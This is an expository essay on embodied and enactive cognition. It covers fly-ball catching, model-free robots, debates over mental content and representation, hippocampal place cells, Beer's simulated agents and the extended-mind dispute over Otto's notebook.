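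The simulation undermines a common argument against prediction. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, reason that a fielder who had computed the landing point would run straight to it, and that outfielders don't usually run straight. But the simulated fielder predicts and still runs along a curve, because its long-range predictions are so unreliable that it does better to keep watching the ball. When the ball is too fast for that, the fielder turns away and runs, much as Willie Mays did before his over-the-shoulder catch in the 1954 World Series. The simulation doesn't show that people have such a model, because practice could have taught them a simple rule that happens to be close to the best possible strategy.

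Changing the strength of gravity is a better test, because a fielder who follows Chapman's rule doesn't need to know how strong gravity is, whereas one who predicts the ball's flight has to assume some value for it. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, analysed how 11 people ran after virtual footballs in normal gravity and in gravity that was 10 per cent stronger or weaker. In stronger gravity, people's paths curved further away from the ball, as if they expected it to stay up longer than it did. Acceleration cancellation could not reproduce this pattern, even with extra adjustable parameters. A predictive model could, if it used a weighted average of about 19 per cent normal gravity and 81 per cent simulated gravity. In normal gravity, this model and acceleration cancellation predict nearly the same paths, which explains why Fink's results had seemed to favour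 the rule.

The balls landed only 3 metres from where people started, so the task was much easier than a real outfielder's. The result is still good evidence that people rely on more than the changing angle. The influence of normal gravity must come from a person's past, either a lifetime on Earth or earlier trials. Aguado and López-Moliner doubt that it has to be an internal representation of gravity.

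Fielders also have to judge whether they can reach a ball at all, which is a judgement about an affordance. Wilson and Golonka suggest that fielders can use Chapman's rule to do this, because a fielder who is running at top speed and still can't cancel the acceleration won't reach the ball. However, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that people don't base these judgements on acceleration cancellation.

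### Robots without a world model

It is hard to prove that a person has no inner model of the world, but engineers know what they have put into a robot. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, had such a model. Its computers turned camera images into logical statements about where things were, searched for a series of actions that would achieve a goal, such as pushing a block into another room, and carried out the plan. Shakey was slow, and it worked only in tidy rooms with plain walls and large, simple blocks.

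In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks at MIT began building robots with no central model. Their behaviour came in layers, each connecting sensors to movement by itself. In one early robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the robot would still avoid obstacles if the higher layers failed. A later robot, Herbert, collected drinks cans from desks in the laboratory. One layer drove it up to a can, and another stretched out the arm whenever the wheels stopped turning. No part of the robot sent the arm a message that there was a can to pick up. Brooks argued that a robot can use the world as its own model, by checking its sensors again whenever it needs information.

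Wilson and Golonka describe an even simpler case, in which Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst built small robots whose only rule was to turn away from any obstacle they detected. The sensors at the front were switched off, so a robot that hit a block head-on pushed it along until it detected an obstacle at its side. It then turned away and left the block behind. Several robots together gathered scattered blocks into heaps. They appeared to be tidying up, although nothing in them represented a heap or a tidy floor.

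These machines show that complicated behaviour doesn't require an equally complicated plan. But working without a model has limits. Maja Matarić, in Brooks's own laboratory, built a layered robot that stored a map of landmarks so that it could find its way back to them. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, began selling robot vacuum cleaners in 2002. The first ones had no maps, but in 2015 the company introduced one that built a map so that it could clean a floor systematically.

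Walking machines show how much the build of a body can contribute. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines that walked down a gentle slope with no motor and no controller. Gravity replaced the energy they lost at each step, and the shape and weight of the legs produced the gait. In 2005 Steven Collins, Andy Ruina, Russ Tedrake and Martijn Wisse described three machines based on this design, with small motors that let them walk on level ground. They measured the cost of walking as the energy used, divided by the machine's weight times the distance:

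| | Total energy cost | Cost of the mechanical work alone |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell machine | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft machine | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT machine | 10.5 | 0.02 |
| Honda's Asimo (estimates) | 3.2 | 1.6 |

A 50-kilogram body with a cost of transport of 0.2 uses about 100 joules per metre, and one with a cost of transport of 3.2 uses about 1,600. Asimo, a humanoid robot, used motors to keep its joints on precise paths, whereas the other machines let their legs swing. The Delft and MIT machines used a lot of energy in total because their builders had not tried to save it elsewhere, for example in the electronics. Asimo could also climb stairs, so some of the extra energy it used went towards versatility. The machines with swinging legs show that a regular pattern of behaviour doesn't require stored instructions for producing it, although walking down a slope is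 not thinking.

### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin want a more general conclusion than such examples can support. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), they argue that basic cognition, meaning all cognition that doesn't involve language or other public symbols, has no content. In *Extensive enactivism* (2014), Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin use "content" in the usual sense, for what makes a state correct or incorrect.

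Hutto and Myin's argument concerns naturalistic theories, which try to explain the mind using only what the natural sciences can provide. The sciences can provide covariance, for example between the height of the mercury in a thermometer and the temperature of a room. Someone who knows about this covariance can learn the temperature from the mercury, but it is only a relation between two quantities and doesn't make the mercury true or false. Theorists who use "information" to mean covariance therefore have a scientifically respectable notion that isn't content, while those who use it to mean something that can be true or false have assumed the content they set out to explain. Hutto and Myin call this dilemma the hard problem of content.

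Many naturalists already agreed that covariance isn't enough for content, and added biological function. Ruth Millikan is the best-known defender of this approach, called teleosemantics. A frog, for example, snaps at passing flies but also at small pellets. The state that makes it snap covaries with small, dark, moving things in general, but natural selection preserved the state because it helped frogs catch food. When a pellet triggers the state, it fails to perform this function, and teleosemanticists explain misrepresentation as a failure of this kind.

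Hutto and Myin accept that functions create norms but deny that these are norms of truth. A heart that stops pumping has failed to do its job, but it hasn't represented anything falsely. They also use an argument from Jerry Fodor, which Thompson (2018) explains in *Evolving Enactivism*, a review of their second book. The frog's state might represent a fly, or food, or a small dark moving dot. Where frogs evolved, these usually occurred together, so natural selection could not favour one description over the others. Fodor argued that a frog's evolutionary success depends on how many flies it catches, however anyone describes them.

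Teleosemanticists give different answers. Millikan holds that the state represents food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught some. Karen Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the cells in the frog's visual system have the function of detecting such things. Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2022 that content needs to be only as definite as the animal's purposes require. This seems right, since a map can be wrong about where a road goes even if nothing settles whether the line stands for the road or the tarmac.

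The comparison with the heart is harder to answer, but the heart does its job without corresponding to anything, whereas the frog's state is useful because it occurs when there is a fly about. If a state guides an animal by corresponding to something else, it is reasonable to call it inaccurate when the correspondence fails. Marcin Miłkowski objected in 2015, with good reason, that the dilemma misses theories of this sort because they never relied on covariance alone. Hutto and Myin's argument works well against anyone who treats every correlation as content. To defeat the better theories, however, they have to insist that accuracy requires something more like making a claim, which teleosemanticists needn't accept.

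### Directedness without content

If the frog doesn't represent the fly, Hutto and Myin still have to explain how its behaviour is directed at the fly. They call this directedness "ur-intentionality", a primitive kind of aboutness that involves no truth or accuracy. They explain it using Millikan's account of functions, but reject her account of content. The frog's state has the function of targeting flies because of its selection history. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it misses its target without getting any fact wrong.

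Hutto and Myin think much of human cognition works this way too. They explain other skills by a history of practice, just as they explained telling soft things from hard ones. On this view, the people in Aguado and López-Moliner's experiment had a trained tendency to run in certain ways, but no belief about gravity, conscious or unconscious.

Thompson agrees that basic cognition needs no inner representations, but he thinks Hutto and Myin are wrong to give up content as well. A tired person may see a chair as somewhere to sit, while someone changing a light bulb sees it as something to stand on. Both are directed at the same chair, but it appears to them differently. Phenomenologists count the way an object appears as part of an experience's content, and they don't think this has to be a representation in the head. Thompson complains that Hutto and Myin give no reason to think basic cognition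 lacks content of this kind. The dispute is partly about the word "content", but Hutto and Myin do need to say more than which object an animal is directed at. They could perhaps explain the difference in how the chair appears by what each person is ready to do with it.

### How content arrives with language

Radical enactivists accept that people have thoughts that are true or false. They think these thoughts depend on public language and that people acquired them in two steps. At first, our ancestors could respond to one another's attention and actions without representing them, as an infant might look where an adult is looking. This let them imitate and correct one another, and so learn together. Communities then developed public symbols and shared norms for using them. The norms for making claims are crucial, because anyone who makes a claim has to treat things as being a certain way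 regardless of what anyone says about them. An adult enforces such a norm by correcting a child who points at a cow and says "horse".

Thompson regards this as a proposal for an account more than an account. Hutto and Myin don't explain in any detail how public symbols could develop among creatures whose minds had no content. To correct the child, the adult has to take the animal to be a cow, which looks like a state with content, and the first speakers had no earlier speakers to learn it from. Miłkowski accuses them of a double standard, because they demand that others build content out of contentless materials but don't hold their own account of language to the same requirement. Radical enactivists could reply that the practice and the ability to take part in it developed together, by small steps. That is plausible, but a teleosemanticist can say the same about the frog. (Critics also suspect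 a new dualism here, between minds with content and minds without it.)

### What animals pick up

Ecological psychologists and radical enactivists agree that much skilled action needs no inner descriptions, but they disagree about information. Gibson's followers say that animals "pick up" information about affordances. To Hutto and Myin, this seems to imply that light contains messages for animals to receive, which would bring back content. They hold that there are only covariances, to which evolution and learning have made animals sensitive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, radical enactivists regard talk of organisms processing information in this sense as mere metaphor.

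Thompson thinks they have misread Gibson. For Gibson, a pattern in the light is information about an affordance if it specifies that affordance, and picking it up means letting it guide what one does. When the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises steadily, a fielder is on course to catch the ball, and the fielder can use this pattern without receiving any message.

The reply works, but it makes an animal's mistakes hard to explain. If a pattern occurs only when the affordance is present, an animal that follows the pattern should never go wrong. Some ecological psychologists require patterns to guarantee affordances in this way, but Anthony Chemero, in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), allowed that regularities with exceptions can also provide information. An animal can then make a mistake by relying on a regularity where it doesn't hold, as people may when they run after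 a virtual ball in unfamiliar gravity. But what Chemero calls information is very close to what Hutto and Myin call covariance, so their disagreement with him seems to be mostly about words.

The older dispute between enactivists and ecological psychologists is about the world that the information concerns. Varela, Thompson and Rosch objected in 1991 that Gibson's affordances belong to an environment that exists before the animal acts, whereas they thought an organism's activity helps to bring its world forth. Edward Baggs and Chemero tried to reconcile the two views in 2021 by distinguishing the surroundings of a typical member of a species from those of a particular individual. A high ball may be catchable for people in general but not for someone who has never played, and practice can make it catchable for that person without changing the ball.

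## Whether thinking needs inner representations

A fielder can keep watching the ball, and Brooks's robots could check their sensors whenever they needed information. But people also think about things they can't observe at the time, such as a childhood home or a holiday they might take next year. If thinking needs inner representations anywhere, it probably needs them for thoughts like these. Before looking for them, we need to know what a state would have to do to count as a representation.

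### What a state has to do

In *The Revolution will not be Optimised*, Wheeler (2015) notes that some cognitive scientists call any inner state a representation if it covaries with something outside. If covariation were enough, there would be no dispute, because nobody doubts that brains contain such states. Many philosophers agree with Hutto and Myin that it isn't enough, so Wheeler concludes that antirepresentationalists must be denying representations in some richer sense.

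The philosopher William Ramsey proposed in 2007 that to count as a representation, a state should do a job like that of an ordinary one, such as a map. A state that merely passes a cause along, as the wire of a doorbell does, wouldn't qualify. In 2016 Paweł Gładziejewski set out four conditions for the comparison, which a street map illustrates. Its layout matches that of the streets, and it guides a walker's choices. The walker can use it at home, before setting out, and can discover that it is wrong, for instance by meeting a wall where it shows a road.

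*The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (2023) defends an account of map-like representation, but treats its conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a brain state that failed some of them might still represent in another way. Antirepresentationalists therefore can't prove their case just by showing that brains contain no maps.

### Thinking about absent things

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described some tasks as "representation-hungry". Many of these involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. Someone thinking about unicorns can't use the world as its own model, because the world contains none. Someone deciding where to saw through a tree has to consider cuts they haven't made. Other representation-hungry tasks involve abstract properties. Someone rescuing valuables from a burning house might take a painting, a stamp album and a hard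 drive, which look nothing alike. No simple pattern in the light distinguishes valuable things, so Clark and Toribio argue that the person needs an inner state that all of these objects produce and that stands for their value.

Antirepresentationalists reply that a creature can perform a task concerning something absent without containing a substitute for it. Someone who moves house and keeps reaching for the light switch on the wrong side of the door is responding to a switch that isn't there, but a trained habit seems enough to explain this. Radical enactivists can also accept that thoughts about unicorns have content, since they think people acquire such thoughts with language. Animals that deal flexibly with absent things are harder for them to explain.

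The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mohan Matthen's example of an animal that knows how to get from A to B and from A to C, and works out from this how to get from B to C. If B is 30 metres north of A and C is 40 metres east of A, the direct route from B to C is 50 metres, ending 40 metres east and 30 metres south of B. Neither familiar route has that length or direction, and joining the two would take the animal back through A, a distance of 70 metres. Matthen, a philosopher, argues that an animal that takes the direct route must represent how A, B and C are related.

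Real animals do take shortcuts, but they may not need an inner map to do so. An animal at B that can see a tall tree near C can just walk towards it. Andrew Bennett argued in 1996 that no experiment had yet excluded such explanations. It is also hard to know whether a wild animal's route is new. Lee Harten, Yossi Yovel and colleagues solved that problem in 2020 by tracking young fruit bats from their first flight outdoors, and found that the bats took direct routes they had never flown before. The bats seem to rely on what they can see, so an antirepresentationalist can still ask whether they are consulting a map or recognising the view from a new angle.

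Matthen, in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, makes a broader argument from learning. Brooks's machines stored nothing about what they met, whereas even a sea hare, a marine slug with about 20,000 neurons, can learn to withdraw its gill at a signal it used to ignore. Matthen calls this change a stored representation of a regularity in the environment. Hutto and Myin would say that the slug has only acquired a new tendency, and the example doesn't rule this out. Matthen's example of a dog is harder to explain this way. A dog that has learned to expect food at five and doesn't get it will sit by its bowl, bother its owner, whine and slobber. One thing learned affects all these behaviours, and a single inner state that represents it seems a better explanation than a separate change to each behaviour.

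Matthen also has an answer to the hard problem of content. Suppose Sally has one inner state that covaries with rain and another that covaries with the fact that rain will stop the match. Covariance alone doesn't ensure that these two states will lead her to expect no match. But if her brain is organised so that they do, it uses them in a way that respects the logic of the information they carry, and Matthen thinks this organisation gives them content. He therefore doesn't need a kind of information richer than covariance. Experimenters can test for such content by looking for states that combine in ways that make sense given what they are supposed to be about.

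### Place cells and replay

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fired mainly when the rat was in a particular place. Such a cell might just be responding to what the rat sees there, so better evidence for an inner map comes from moments when the cells' activity doesn't match the rat's position.

To find such moments, researchers record how often each cell fires in each place, then use later firing to infer the place. Suppose that in a short interval cell 1 fires twice on average when the rat is by the door and 0.5 times when it is at a feeder, and that cell 2 does the reverse. Now cell 1 stays silent and cell 2 fires twice. If the cells fire randomly around these averages (following a Poisson distribution), this result is 16 times as probable at the feeder as at the door. If both places were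 equally probable beforehand, Bayes's rule gives the feeder a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent, even if the rat is by the door.

When a rat pauses or sleeps, its place cells often fire in the order they would follow on a run, compressed into a fraction of a second. Researchers call this replay, although in 2010 Anoopum Gupta, David Redish and colleagues found sequences that corresponded to paths the rats had never taken. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported on rats searching for food in an arena with 36 identical wells, including a "home" well they returned to repeatedly. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells tended to fire in a sequence leading from its current position to the home well. The rat then tended to take that path, even when it had not travelled between those two points before, which makes it similar to Matthen's animal.

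More recent studies have found other mismatches between hippocampal activity and the rat's position. In 2023 Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues decoded rats' hippocampal activity in real time and let the rats use it to control a virtual world. The rats learned to move an object to a goal by producing the activity associated with the goal's location, without going there. Abraham Vollan, Richard Gardner, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser reported in 2025 that as a rat runs, the decoded position repeatedly sweeps ahead of it, alternating between left and right. Some sweeps reached places the rat had never visited and couldn't get to.

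A replayed sequence that leads to a goal may not be a plan. Anna Gillespie, Loren Frank and colleagues found in 2021 that replay in their rats reflected places of past reward and did not predict where the rats would go next. In people, it is less certain that replay occurs during rest at all. Yunzhe Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that after people saw pictures in a scrambled order and applied a rule for unscrambling them, their brain activity at rest followed the unscrambled order. In 2025, Simon Kern and colleagues used the same kind of analysis and found no replay at rest. But when they added artificial replay to their recordings, the method detected it only at rates above one event a second, so their result doesn't show that replay was absent.

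Another worry is that only the researchers, and not the rat, are reading the code. Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by using light to activate a few of a mouse's place cells. When they activated cells for the place in a virtual corridor where the mouse usually got a reward, it tended to lick as though it had arrived. A radical enactivist could say that the mouse's history has linked this activity to licking. But the link exists because the activity normally occurs at the reward location, and here it occurred somewhere else, which is very close to saying that the researchers misled the mouse about where it was.

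### Circles and diamonds

Randall Beer's simulated agents are a useful check on such interpretations, because he can inspect every part of them. In 2003 he described one that slides from side to side while a circle or a diamond falls towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, sets out its network of 14 neurons, of which seven receive sensory input, five are interneurons and two drive the movement. The activity s of interneuron i changes according to

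τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ oⱼ

Here τ sets how slowly the neuron responds, w is the strength of the connection from neuron j, and o is that neuron's output, a number that rises with its activity. The agent's sideways velocity is 5 times the difference between the outputs of the two motor neurons, and the object falls at a speed of 3. If the motor outputs are 0.9 and 0.3, the agent moves sideways as fast as the object falls. The full system has 16 equations, one for each of the 14 activities and the two positions.

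Beer used simulated evolution to set the strengths of the connections. The resulting agent swept back and forth beneath the object before settling under it or moving away, a strategy he hadn't built in.

To explain this, Beer calculated the velocity the agent would settle at if the object stayed at a fixed position relative to it. He repeated this for every position and charted the regions where the agent heads towards the object and those where it heads away. He then drew the agent's actual paths on the chart. The agent turns round if it spends long enough in a region for its velocity to adjust, and overshoots if it leaves sooner. The charts for circles and diamonds differ, so the agent ends up under circles and to the side of diamonds.

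Beer remarked that the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds", since the distinction emerges only as the network, the body and the falling object interact. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that models like this show people were wrong to expect certain behaviours to require internal representations. This is a fair conclusion about sorting objects by shape, but the task isn't representation-hungry, because the object stays within the agent's reach until the end.

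Clark raises another objection in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. Beer's mathematics treats brain, body and surroundings alike. One of his diagrams, for example, plots the object's height, the agent's horizontal position and the output of a single interneuron on its three axes. Clark imagines a child playing the same task as a video game. She may move the wrong way, know at once that it is a mistake, and be unable to stop. Adults do something similar when they read a sign telling them not to flush a toilet and flush it anyway. In both cases there is a gap between what people know and what they do. Beer's agent has no such gap, so nothing distinguishes its misjudging the shape from its failing to catch the object.

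Clark suspects that a system that really knew the difference between the shapes would contain states that code for each one. He admits that he may seem to be raising the standard, and in a way he is, since dynamicists had only just produced an agent that could sort shapes. But Gładziejewski lists noticing one's own mistakes among the things a map lets people do, and Beer's agent can't do that.

### One agent, two descriptions

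Beer and Paul Williams later studied an agent that did have to deal with something absent. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer explains that the agent has to catch the second of two objects only if it is smaller than the first, which is gone by the time the second falls.

Information theory gives a way to measure how much information about the first object's size remains. Suppose the object is equally likely to be large or small, so that its size carries 1 bit of information. If someone who could see only the network's state could guess the size correctly 90 per cent of the time, whichever size it was, that state would carry about 0.53 bits of information about the size. Some part of the system must carry such information for the agent to do better than chance, but it needn't be the network. For example, an agent could move left after a large object and right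 after a small one, and use its position as the record.

In 2015 Beer and Williams traced how information about the two sizes moved through the agent's neurons and combined to produce a decision. They also described the same agent using attractors. Early in the second object's fall, the network's state moves towards the same attractor whatever the objects' sizes. Later a bifurcation produces two attractors, and whether the network moves towards catching or avoiding depends on the state the first object left it in. Beer regards information theory and dynamical systems theory as "distinct mathematical lenses" that can be applied to any system, and thinks the useful question is how their explanations are related.

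In 2007, Beer, Phattanasri and Hillel Chiel built an agent that illustrates a similar point about computation. It had to learn which of two smells predicted edible food, and to relearn this whenever the smells swapped roles. The simplest successful network had three neurons whose activity changed continuously. But when the researchers recorded the network's state just after each smell and each reward or punishment, the states fell into separate clusters. The researchers could therefore summarise the agent as a machine that moves between a few discrete states, much like Turing's table.

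Van Gelder had presented continuous change as an alternative to computing, but these agents fit both descriptions. They don't settle the dispute about content, because information in this mathematical sense is only covariance. Still, the agent that compares sizes uses a trace of an absent object to decide what to do, which is much of what people wanted representations to explain.

### Movement as computation

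Neuroscientists who study movement have largely stopped choosing between the two descriptions. They used to ask mainly what each cell in the motor cortex stands for, such as the direction of a reach. In 2012 Mark Churchland, John Cunningham, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues treated the activity of a whole population of cells as a single point moving through a state space. During monkeys' reaches, the point tended to move in curves that resembled parts of a circle. The simplest equations for such a rotation are

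dx/dt = −ωy

dy/dt = ωx

Suppose x drives a muscle. If the state starts at x = 1 and y = 0, then x = cos ωt, and the muscle pulls and then relaxes. If it starts at x = 0 and y = 1, then x = −sin ωt, and the muscle relaxes and then pulls. The same equations produce both movements, so preparing a movement can mean reaching the right starting point, and no cell has to stand for the direction or speed of the hand.

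This sounds like van Gelder's programme, but Shenoy and others called it "computation through neural population dynamics". They treat the network's starting state and later signals as the input, and the network computes by changing as its equations describe. Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2025 that these patterns of change are hard to alter. They had monkeys move a cursor with their motor cortex activity, and challenged them to produce the usual sequence of activity in reverse. The monkeys couldn't do it, which suggests that the network's connections constrain the paths its activity can take.

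Representations haven't disappeared from this research either. Jonathan Michaels, Andrew Pruszynski and colleagues (2025) gave people and monkeys cues about the likely direction of a push to their arm. Before the push, activity in the monkeys' motor cortex varied with the probability of each direction. The cues also improved the corrections that followed the push. It is natural to describe this activity as an expectation about a push that hasn't happened yet. The researchers do so, and they also treat the activity as a position in a state space.

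The rotations may depend on more than the motor cortex. In 2021 Hari Teja Kalidindi, Stephen Scott and colleagues trained simulated networks to control an arm and found rotations even when the neurons had no recurrent connections. Signals returning from the arm could produce the pattern. They also found rotations in the somatosensory cortex of monkeys.

### Whether equations explain

Researchers who agree on an equation can still disagree about whether it explains anything. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism responsible, and the relations between them correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. By this standard, the finger-coordination model describes the coordination without explaining it, because its variable is the relation between the fingers and not anything that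 produces that relation. Zednik reports Craver's objection that such a model can predict what would happen in other conditions without showing why the pattern holds or when it would break down.

In a 2002 study, Steven Kennerley and colleagues tested people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. When these people drew circles continuously with both hands, their hands did not stay in time with each other as other people's do. Nobody would expect this from the equation.

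Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein answer that cognitive science needs several kinds of explanation, and that a law can explain without a mechanism. They could point out that the equation also fits two people swinging their legs while watching each other, even though no nerve fibres connect their brains. A mechanism explains why one person's hands are coupled, but not why such different systems behave alike once coupled. Kaplan and Craver would call the shared pattern one more thing to explain. But it can probably also serve as an explanation, just as Newton's law of gravity explains the tides even though the attraction between masses itself needs explaining.

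Zednik rejects both sides' assumption that dynamical models don't describe mechanisms. Scientists can use differential equations to describe a mechanism as well as a law. In the model of the A-not-B error, the three inputs to the field divide reaching into simpler operations, and Thelen and her colleagues speculated about where in the brain such a field might be. Joel Walmsley had classed the model as a law because it is a single equation from which one can deduce predictions. Zednik replies that whether an equation describes a law or a mechanism depends on what its terms stand for.

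Beer's analysis of the circle-catching agent fits Zednik's account even better. Beer divided the system into the embodied network and its environment, and described how each affects the other. He then explained the network's part by charting four interneurons separately and showing that the four charts together roughly reproduce the chart for the whole network. The division is an approximation, because the object keeps moving while the network settles, but it still helps to explain when the agent overshoots and when it turns round.

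If Zednik is right, dynamicists lose one way of avoiding representations. Once a model has identifiable parts, researchers can ask what each part carries information about and what the rest of the system does with it. Beer, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, also gives up on a single dynamical hypothesis, arguing that dynamical approaches differ too much from one another and that the mathematics alone isn't a theory.

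### What would settle the dispute

The answer depends a great deal on which conditions a representation has to meet:

| Condition | Beer's circle catcher | Beer and Williams's agent | Place cells in rats and mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with something outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guides behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some tasks |
| Does so when the thing is absent | No | Yes | Probably |
| Has a structure that matches the thing's | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
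| Lets the system notice its own errors | No | No | Not shown |

Place cells for neighbouring places tend to fire one after another, so the order in which they fire matches the structure of the space. The cells themselves don't have to be next to each other in the brain.

The best evidence for representations would come from making an inner state inaccurate and finding that the animal went wrong in just the way the state's supposed content predicts. The experiment on licking mice is an early example. In a stronger one, altering a rat's replayed route would send the rat along the altered path. Antirepresentationalists would have a better case if changing the decoded routes made no difference to where rats went, and a better one still if an animal reliably took new shortcuts although nothing inside it carried information about how the places were related.

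Hutto and Myin could accept all the positive results and still deny that the rat's states have content, because they reserve the term for something more like making a claim. No hippocampal recording could refute that, so this part of the dispute is about what to call the states. Whether animals have inner states that stand in for absent places, however, is a factual question, and the evidence now favours the view that they do. That doesn't mean they use such states for everything. A rat that can replay a route across a maze may not need one to step over an obstacle in front of it.

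## Whether body and world are parts of the mind or only causes

Rats' brains seem to represent places where the rats are not. People can also keep representations of such places outside their heads, for instance by writing down an address. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers argue that a written address can be part of a person's mind in the same way as a remembered one.

### Otto's notebook

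Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that players need about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their imagination, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and the button seems to differ from the implant only in where it is. This suggests a general rule, the parity principle, which says that a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

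Clark and Chalmers extend this from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition too, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers say that he also believed it before he looked it up. If a twin with an identical brain and body had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have a different belief and walk to a different street.

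Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily find the information in it, and trusts what he finds without checking. He also wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it, though they are unsure whether a belief requires this. They think the Internet would usually fail several of these conditions, but that a spouse or a regular waiter might sometimes meet them.

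The differences between Otto and Inga don't refute the argument. Somebody could steal Otto's notebook, but Inga's memory could also fail her if she got drunk. Otto has to look at a page, but Clark and Chalmers reply that this counts as perceiving something outside his mind only if we have already decided that the notebook is outside it. The philosopher Brie Gertler objects by denying that beliefs are part of a person's mind when the person isn't thinking about them. That would exclude Inga's stored belief as well as Otto's. Clark and Chalmers consider this consistent but extreme, because it leaves very little of a person's mind while they are thinking about something else.

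The argument about Otto is functionalist, since it identifies a belief by what it does. Dynamicists argue instead that things that continually affect one another form a single system. Clark and Chalmers use this idea too when they point out that removing the outside part can reduce a person's abilities just as removing part of the brain would. Otto's notebook is a poor example of such a system, because it lies unchanged until he writes in it. A blind person's cane is a better one, since each sweep changes what the hand feels, which guides the next sweep.

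### The bowling ball

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think both routes can lead to a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The surface of a bowling alley affects how a ball spins, but the spinning takes place only in the ball. Similarly, a cane or a notebook can closely affect someone's thinking without any of the thinking taking place in it.

Clark replies that nobody claimed the notebook itself thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, and the question is whether the notebook, like the neuron, is part of a larger system that does. The bowling example also depends on which process we consider. Spinning takes place in the ball, but bowling a strike involves the ball, the alley and the pins. So Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone isn't enough to make the notebook part of the mind, but to exclude it they must also show that remembering is more like spinning than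 like bowling a strike.

They try to do this with a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that distinguishes cognitive processes from others. Their main proposal is that cognitive processes involve non-derived content. The ink marks in Otto's notebook mean 53rd Street only because English speakers use such marks that way, so their content derives from a convention. They argue that Inga's memory is about 53rd Street without any such convention.

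Clark answers with the example of someone who imagines two overlapping circles to work out whether some artists are also bankers. It is only by convention that the overlap stands for people who are both, but imagining it is surely part of thinking. Adams and Aizawa allow a cognitive process to include some derived content as long as it also includes some that isn't derived. The imagined circles can then be part of a cognitive process, but so can Otto's notebook, because the process that includes it also includes non-derived content in Otto's brain. If they required every part of the process to have non-derived content, they would exclude the circles along with the notebook. John O'Regan (who is not the co-author of the sensorimotor theory) concludes in a doctoral thesis that non-derived content can't settle whether something is part of the mind or only an aid to it, and that the debate has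 therefore stalled.

Radical enactivists deny that basic cognition has content, so they reject this mark. Hutto and colleagues argue that internalists then lose their best reason for confining the mind to the brain. Even if internalists do lose it, that isn't a reason to count anything outside the brain as part of the mind. Wheeler, who defends a functionalist case for the extended mind, raises this objection to radical enactivism, but admits that functionalism is also incomplete. It allows the same calculation to take place in the head or with pen and paper, which shows only that a mind could extend beyond the brain. He thinks we need a mark of the cognitive that doesn't mention location to show that some minds do.

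### Rupert's cheaper explanation

Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that psychologists can explain everything Otto does without revising their idea of the mind. They can say that Otto wants to see the exhibition, believes that his notebook contains the address, and looks it up. On this embedded view, the notebook is a tool that a brain-based mind uses skilfully. Clark and Chalmers object that this explanation includes an unnecessary step, just as it would be unnecessary to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory.

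Rupert replies that human memory has features that notebooks lack. Once people have learned to pair the name "John" with "Mary", that pair interferes with learning to pair "John" with "Sally". Otto can write the second pair in his notebook as easily as the first. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, adds that people reconstruct the past when they remember it, whereas a page keeps what somebody wrote.

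A defender of Otto can say that these details don't matter. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman whose memory is connected unusually slowly to the rest of her mind, and they think she still has beliefs. A Martian whose memories never interfered with one another would presumably have beliefs too. In 2009 Mark Sprevak imagined a Martian that stores its memories as ink marks inside its head. A definition of memory loose enough to include this Martian will also include Otto's notebook, but it may also include library books that somebody has a card to borrow but has never opened. Sprevak took this as a reason to doubt functionalism.

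John Sutton has defended extended cognition differently, arguing that notebooks are useful because they don't work like brains. A written list stays the same while memory drifts, and the two together achieve more than either alone. This deals with the differences Rupert mentions, but it gives up the similarity that the parity principle depends on, so Sutton needs another reason to count the list as part of the mind rather than a tool.

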